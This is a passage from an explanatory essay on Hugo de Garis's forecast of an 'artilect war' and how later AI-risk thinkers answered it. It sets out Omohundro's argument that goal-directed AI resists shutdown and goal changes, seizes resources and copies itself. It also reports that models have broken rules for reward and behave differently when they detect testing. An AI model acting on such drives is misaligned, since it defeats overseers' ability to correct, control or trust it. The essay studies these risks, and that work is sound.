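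Cowan does not name de Garis, describing him only as a Frenchman who teaches computer science at a Chinese university. He also gets the cause of the war wrong. De Garis's camps fight over whether to build artilects at all, and most of the killing happens before any exist to have rights. Cowan also believed that de Garis's main complaint was that Kurzweil endorsed the dominion of robots, which would be strange coming from a self-declared Cosmist. Cowan was a technology investor who had listened closely enough to be annoyed, yet he came away with a different prediction from the one de Garis had been making for 20 years. His muddled review alone doesn't show what most viewers understood.

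The film's format may have contributed to the confusion. Scientific American's review, *The Immortal Ambitions of Ray Kurzweil*, notes that critics state their disagreements but nobody argues with Kurzweil directly, so viewers cannot tell who has the better case. Kurzweil and de Garis disagreed about whether people would face the machines as rivals or become part of them.

### Would merging prevent the war?

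Kurzweil expects people to amplify their own minds with technology until human and machine intelligence merge. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he said that people who would rather stay biological "really won't notice it", except that machine intelligence would look to them like "transcendent servants". If he is right, there will be people with various amounts of machinery in them and a minority who abstain and live comfortably, rather than artilects on one side and humans on the other.

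In *Transhumanism* (2014), an essay published by IEET and subtitled "No Gigadeath War", Kris Notaro applied a similar idea to de Garis. He pointed out that people already alter their minds with caffeine and antidepressants, and that gene therapy for better thinking, or a wireless link between brain and computer, might come to seem as normal to most of them. He also thought conscious machines were a long way off and that a singularity would probably produce a compassionate intelligence, though he left that argument for another article. He concluded that transhumanism was inevitable but a gigadeath war was not.

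The comparison with caffeine is helpful for the early steps, since people rarely fight over small improvements that they can buy for themselves. But Notaro spends much of the essay appealing for peace, because he thinks opponents exist. He worries that religious fundamentalists and the far right might "rebel against technological innovations" if they took de Garis seriously, and he asks both sides not to start a war. He also wants better housing and health care, the end of standing armies, and enough cooperation to put Fox News out of business. If peace depends on all that, it is hardly secure. Telling frightened people that what they fear is inevitable might bring some of them round, but it could persuade others that they had to act quickly.

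De Garis thought that merging would make matters worse. In the 2008 paper, his Terrans see little difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect, and they are horrified that their own children could become utterly alien to them. He argued that as more Cyborgs appeared in everyday life, the Terrans would become alarmed and attack sooner, targeting Cyborgs as well as Cosmists. Kurzweil's servants would not calm them either, because Terrans would see a servant vastly more intelligent than its master as an artilect, and its present good behaviour would not guarantee its future behaviour.

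This is a strong reply to the claim that merging *must* prevent a war. It is weaker as a prediction that merging will cause one, because the Cyborgs would have to be alarming while they were still few enough to attack. The first people with implants would presumably be only a little cleverer than everyone else, and it is hard to imagine a coup against a world government because of them. If implants then became popular, the remaining Terrans would be a minority planning to kill the majority. The danger lies in the period between these two stages. That period might last for decades if implants spread slowly, like an expensive medical treatment, but if they spread as fast as mobile phones did, it could be over before the Terrans had organized.

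De Garis had said that merging could keep the peace only if everyone changed at the same rate. This condition is stricter than necessary. People could change at very different rates and still avoid a war, as long as those left behind did not mind or, less reassuringly, could not do much about it.

Merging also leaves de Garis's original question unanswered. Engineers could still build an artilect with no person inside it, and people with implants might disagree about that as bitterly as people without them. By de Garis's calculations, a biological brain would add almost nothing to the computing power of the machinery attached to it, so Cyborgs could face competitors that had no interest in keeping the human part.

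### A religious reading

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, was more concerned with where the form of such forecasts came from than with whether they would come true. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation within the world, the desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in popular books on robotics and AI, whose writers feel trapped in slow, forgetful bodies, look forward to a world of pure computation, and expect to enter it by uploading their minds into machines.

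Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, treated Moravec's and Kurzweil's books as the principal texts and de Garis's 2005 book as a supporting one. He cited de Garis for the claim that biological minds can never match machine ones, for the suggestion that the laws of physics may make superintelligent machines inevitable, and for the view that the transition to them is morally good. He thought commentators had missed the "intellectual honesty" with which these writers made their spiritual claims, and he did not accuse the writers of concealing religion in their work. He wanted the claims open to debate because the books influenced public discussion and the reasons for funding research.

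De Garis's Cosmists, who want to build gods, fit this description well, and the Cyborgs, who hope to become gods themselves, fit it even better. The war fits badly because it comes with no promise that people will be saved. In the ancient texts, God defeats evil and the faithful enter the new kingdom. In de Garis's version, either side might win, billions of people die whoever wins, and a Cosmist victory may end with the artilects exterminating everybody.

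Geraci did not assess whether the predictions were accurate, and their religious form does not make them false. His comparison with Japan challenges de Garis more directly. Geraci argued that Shinto and Buddhist ideas had helped people there welcome robots into public life, and Shinto priests even performed rituals when some factories installed their first robots. If attitudes to machines depend this much on religious background, people in different countries may react quite differently to smarter robots, which makes the worldwide split that de Garis expected less likely. However, people who welcome factory robots may not welcome an artilect.

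Geraci's reading also brings de Garis's view closer to that of Goertzel, who had expected any new world war to be about religion, money or national pride. If many people adopted Cosmism as a faith and others opposed it as blasphemy, an artilect war would be partly a war of religion.

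## The dispute with early AI-risk thinkers and the later alignment view

Some of de Garis's critics agreed with him that superintelligent machines could wipe out humanity. He expected people to kill each other over whether to build the machines, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, Steve Omohundro and others came to see the machines' goals as the main danger, whether or not people fought over building them. The problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend is now called alignment.

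### Yudkowsky on de Garis and Joy

The first clash was over de Garis's motives rather than alignment. In June 2000 Bryan Moss posted the announcement of de Garis's Discovery Channel film to a mailing list and joked that it was all Bill Joy's fault. Yudkowsky (2000) replied that de Garis had been issuing warnings long before Joy, but that the two shared a style. He saw no sign that either man cared about preventing the disasters he foresaw, and thought both chose their forecasts and remedies for dramatic effect, citing "Relinquishment?" and "Cosmists versus Terrans?" as examples.

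Joy's remedy was relinquishment, which meant giving up research into the most dangerous technologies. De Garis forecast a split between Cosmists and Terrans but offered hardly any remedy beyond starting the debate early. Yudkowsky was therefore right that de Garis lacked a serious plan. But Yudkowsky gave no reason to think the war wouldn't happen, except that it sounded unrealistic, and de Garis's enjoyment of being on television doesn't make his forecast wrong.

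Yudkowsky also did not oppose building such machines. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) notes that the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence started in California in 2000 with the main goal of developing what Yudkowsky, its researcher, called a friendly AI, with a mind at or above the human level. Pueyo adds that one alleged motive was to crowd out a hostile superintelligence, which would be a reason to hurry. That plan gave Yudkowsky little reason to support relinquishment, whatever he thought of Joy's manner.

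The institute drew on circles that already knew de Garis's work. According to the Canadian magazine Maisonneuve (2010), it began as essentially an email list whose few subscribers included Transhumanists, Extropians and some researchers pursuing AGI. Hal Finney had described the artilect forecast to the Extropians in 1997.

### Two papers at one conference

De Garis and the American computer scientist Omohundro both contributed papers to the first AGI conference in 2008. In de Garis's paper, people do all the fighting, and the machines matter because Terrans fear what they might do.

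Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that an AI system needs careful design to keep it from doing harm, even if its goals are harmless. A machine whose only goal is to win at chess, for example, will win fewer games if someone switches it off, so staying on serves its goal. Acquiring extra computers also serves the goal, because they would let it search more moves. If someone gave it a different goal, it would stop trying to win, so preventing that change serves its present goal too. Almost any other goal would lead to the same behavior. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives".

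Part of the argument comes from economics. A machine that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, but poorer, so it would do better to make its preferences consistent. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) explained that systems that pursue their goals efficiently will therefore tend to copy themselves, break into other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. They will also try to improve themselves, even if their designers never intended it.

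Blay Whitby argued that machines would have no particular motive to act against people. Sotala and Yampolskiy found this view intuitively appealing but thought Omohundro's reasoning was a strong argument against it.

Omohundro's argument also gives the Terrans a better case than de Garis gave them. De Garis said that nobody could predict an artilect, which leaves the size of the risk unknown. Omohundro's argument lets people predict some of its behaviour without understanding its circuits. But it applies to machines that pursue a goal consistently and plan well ahead, and real ones may do so only partly. It also gives no probability of disaster.

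### Yudkowsky's chapter on global risk

By this time Yudkowsky also had an argument about machine goals. He wrote a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). He opened a draft of it (Yudkowsky, 2006) by warning that the greatest danger of AI was "that people conclude too early that they understand it".

Sotala and Yampolskiy recount his argument that an AI could kill people without hating them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else. He also thought an "intelligence explosion" was likely, because a mind that could edit itself could improve the process that was improving it. Natural selection, by contrast, made humans cleverer but stayed much the same itself. The worst case would be a "hard takeoff", in which a machine gains overwhelming power within a few years or less, leaving people the least time to correct mistakes.

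His remedy was to start research on safe design early. This research might show that whole classes of design were unsafe, and people could then avoid them before investing heavily. De Garis's evolved networks would be an obvious candidate for such a class.

In the chapter, Yudkowsky used a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard as an example of "technical failure". Hibbard (2006) replied in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky had confused one type of neural network with reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them. More research could help settle that kind of dispute, but not the disagreement between Cosmists and Terrans over whether a godlike machine is worth more than humanity.

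| | De Garis | Omohundro and Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | People's disagreement over building artilects | Machines pursuing badly chosen goals |
| Who fights whom | Terrans against Cosmists and Cyborgists | Perhaps nobody, if a machine takes control quickly |
| What could be done | Hold the public debate early | Work out safe designs before building powerful machines |
| Does disaster need a war? | Gigadeath does, though artilects could still exterminate people later | No |

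Much of the disagreement is about how quickly AI would rise. De Garis had accepted that a rise lasting less than about five years would leave no time for his war. Yudkowsky most feared a rise that fast, so his worst case would leave no time for de Garis's. A slower rise leaves time for a war but does not remove the alignment problem. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that it could produce many competing AGIs, with those least constrained by respect for human values coming out ahead. A slower rise could also make people complacent for ten years before a sudden jump.

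The two concerns are also connected, because the Terrans are right to fear artilects if nobody can align them. If engineers could make artilects safe and prove it, the Terrans would lose their main reason for a first strike, so alignment research is one of the few things that might make de Garis's war less likely.

### The 2012 essay

De Garis thought such research was a waste of money. In a 2012 essay for *H+ Magazine*, he attacked the Singularity Institute and transhumanists in general. He called the idea of a machine that would stay friendly however it later changed itself "ridiculous, utterly human oriented, naïve and intellectually contemptible". 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012) summarizes his five arguments.

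In one objection, which he called "The Tail Wagging The Dog", de Garis said that humans are not smart enough to anticipate the motives of a creature trillions of trillions of times above them. The objection would be stronger if people had to guess the motives of a mind they had merely come across. They would be building this one, and greater intelligence does not by itself give a machine a reason to drop its original goals. By Omohundro's reasoning, a machine that cared about people would try to go on caring, since a version that stopped would serve them worse. By the same reasoning, a mistake in the original goals would be very hard to correct. De Garis's argument shows that success would be difficult and failure serious, but not that success is impossible.

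Two of the other arguments overlap. De Garis expected future AI to consist of neural networks so complex that the only way to learn what they did would be to run them, by which point it might be too late. He also thought engineers would have to evolve them with genetic algorithms, which makes the results even harder to predict. He was wrong that evolution would be the main method and that the hardware would have to abandon conventional computer design. But the best systems are, as he expected, huge neural networks whose workings nobody fully understands.

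Recent evidence supports his worry about testing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain that training can reward a system for doing what people want without revealing why it does it. Some systems have knowingly broken rules to get a reward. Leading models can frequently tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Still, developers can run a weaker or confined system before a stronger one, so they need not learn everything from a single fatal trial. The evidence counts against the view that alignment is nearly solved, but it comes from the methods tried so far and cannot show that no method will work.

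De Garis's "unsafe mutations" argument is weaker. He feared that cosmic rays would damage molecular-scale circuits and change a friendly machine's goals. Engineers already protect computer memory from bit flips by storing extra bits used to detect and correct errors, and a machine that valued its goals would have reason to protect them. Random damage is also much more likely to break a complicated system than to give it a coherent new purpose.

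His remaining argument was that Terran politicians would ban artilects whatever the institute told them, so there was no point in funding it. 33rd Square called this by far the weakest of the five because someone would build the machines anyway, a conclusion that also follows from de Garis's own arms-race argument. Safety research would be most useful if political bans failed, whereas a successful ban would prevent artilects from being built and leave little prospect of an artilect war.

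### Drowned or augmented

De Garis's quarrel with transhumanists went beyond the institute. In a passage from the essay that a blogger reposted that October (*Human Limits?*, de Garis 2012), he said that technology would "drown" humanity rather than augment it. He wrote that a cubic millimetre of sand has a quintillion (10^18) times the computing capacity of a human brain. A cubic millimetre of quartz has about 8 × 10^19 atoms, which on his usual assumptions about atomic-scale computing could perform about 8 × 10^34 operations a second, compared with 10^16 for the brain. The ratio is about 8 × 10^18, so his figure is right to within a factor of ten if the sand can be turned into a computer.

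De Garis accused transhumanists of being "childishly optimistic" and of focusing on longer lives and better memories while ignoring whether humanity should build artilects at all. This is a reasonable complaint about some of them, but an odd one to make against the Singularity Institute. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. De Garis could fairly say that the institute's plan would fail.

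The website 33rd Square replied that making AI friendly might well be impossible, but that it would be foolish to move towards artilects without trying to build in something like Asimov's Three Laws, even if they didn't work. De Garis had long dismissed those laws as naive, and a safeguard that doesn't work could do harm by making people overconfident. The reply is a better defence of research than of any particular set of rules.

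Steve Richfield, whose reply appeared below the reposted passage, was harsher on the institute than de Garis was. He said he had once agreed with de Garis but now saw the singularity as a religion whose followers wanted to create their own God. He thought anyone who believed in human-friendly AGI must be too stupid to build one, and so was no threat. He worried more about wasted money and about governments regulating competent developers. His reply is mostly abuse, and he leaves de Garis's question unanswered, because the danger could just as well come from competent developers who never considered friendliness.

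### A breakthrough without him

*Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012) introduced a 90-minute interview with de Garis in June 2012. He was then technical consultant on a Hollywood film about "species dominance", his term for the question of whether humans or machines should be dominant. He believed the issue would be mainstream by 2014 because that film was due in 2013 and another was coming from Steven Spielberg.

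He was nearly right about the date. In 2014, according to Pueyo, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists published a widely noticed warning about intelligent machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and Elon Musk said that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. But the discussion followed Yudkowsky's framing, in which everything depended on whether the first superintelligences had friendly or hostile goals. Pueyo complained that this framing treated superintelligence as a technical challenge instead of a political one.

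Pueyo's political worry was very different from de Garis's. He imagined an economy that rewarded only companies' growth, in which engineers had solved the technical side of alignment. Companies run by machines would outcompete the rest, drive wages down to subsistence or below, and eventually stop paying their owners. Most people could lose everything without a war, even if every machine followed its instructions.

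### De Garis in the histories of AI risk

Pueyo's chronology goes from the writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 speech on the singularity to the founding of the Singularity Institute in 2000 and does not mention de Garis. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, also omits him from its short history, which begins with the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and continues through Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good to Hibbard, Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Short histories have to leave people out, but de Garis had published his warning by 1990 and received far more press attention in the 1990s than most later writers on the subject. His absence therefore suggests that later writers did not see their work as growing out of his.

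Longer surveys do cite him, though rarely for the war. Sotala and Yampolskiy list his 2005 book in a footnote among many works arguing that AGI might be a catastrophic or even existential risk. They also cite it as one of four sources on why an arms race could undermine regulation, and they discuss his objection to merging with machines. Under the heading "Let them kill us", they report his suggestion that human extinction might not matter on a cosmic scale. They reply that intelligence and value are different things, since a civilization of brilliant machines might lack consciousness, love or humour. This is a good answer to his Cosmist side, but the passage doesn't mention that he also tried to raise an alarm.

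The closest thing to an artilect war in their survey is the economist James Miller's suggestion that a country losing the race to AGI might launch a nuclear first strike. Roman Yampolskiy's later survey *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists *The Artilect War* among its references, which shows that specialists still knew of the book but gives little evidence of how influential it was.

The Czech philosopher Jedlička gives de Garis's main idea more credit in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He criticizes recent scenarios in which people gradually lose power to AI with little resistance. He proposes the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they *expect* superhuman machines, possibly before any exist. He names de Garis, Butler and Yampolskiy among the few who had imagined a backlash or conflict strong enough to halt or fragment progress, but says such accounts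 generally fail to connect the conflict with wider social conditions.

Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists" facing "anti-AI radicals", who resemble Cosmists and Terrans. But his loyalists are mainly people whose jobs and money depend on AI, and his radicals have lost work or control over their lives. Neither side needs an opinion about humanity's place in the cosmos. This makes the split easier to believe, because people have fought over their livelihoods before, as when English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. It also makes compromise easier, because governments can share out money and protect jobs. Jedlička's present-day examples include hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and screenwriters bargaining over the use of AI. These are very far from the gigadeath de Garis predicted, and Jedlička accepts that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

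### The prediction beside 2025 and 2026

De Garis's arms-race argument has held up better than his division of people into two camps. Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in a race between the United States and China: the other side might win, the race might cause a war, or humanity might lose control of the machines. A country could attack first to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. As in the artilect war, it would have to attack before the machine is finished. But the attacker may want the same machine for itself, so the war would be between two governments both building what de Garis would call artilects.

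Rendall and colleagues are unsure that such a war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a nuclear power seems unlikely to attack another over research that looks harmless. Leaders might risk an attack if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, adds to the danger. Rendall and colleagues also describe a standoff between people and machines in which each side has a reason to strike first, even though both would prefer to cooperate. De Garis had applied the same logic to Terrans and Cosmists.

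De Garis expected AI to advance slowly because he thought the human brain would take decades to decipher, but the recent advances came from training ever larger networks on more data, without an understanding of the brain. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade, and that AI already does a crucial part of the engineering of new AI. If they are right, there may be too little time for the world to divide into two armed camps.

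Some people have nevertheless reached a Terran conclusion through concerns about alignment. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose subtitle describes it as "the case against superintelligent AI". Twenty-five years earlier, Yudkowsky had cited relinquishment as an example of an absurd remedy. Others want to slow AI development without permanently banning its result. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. De Garis's scheme has no obvious place for people who build the machines and also ask governments to slow the work, although he had been in a similar position himself.
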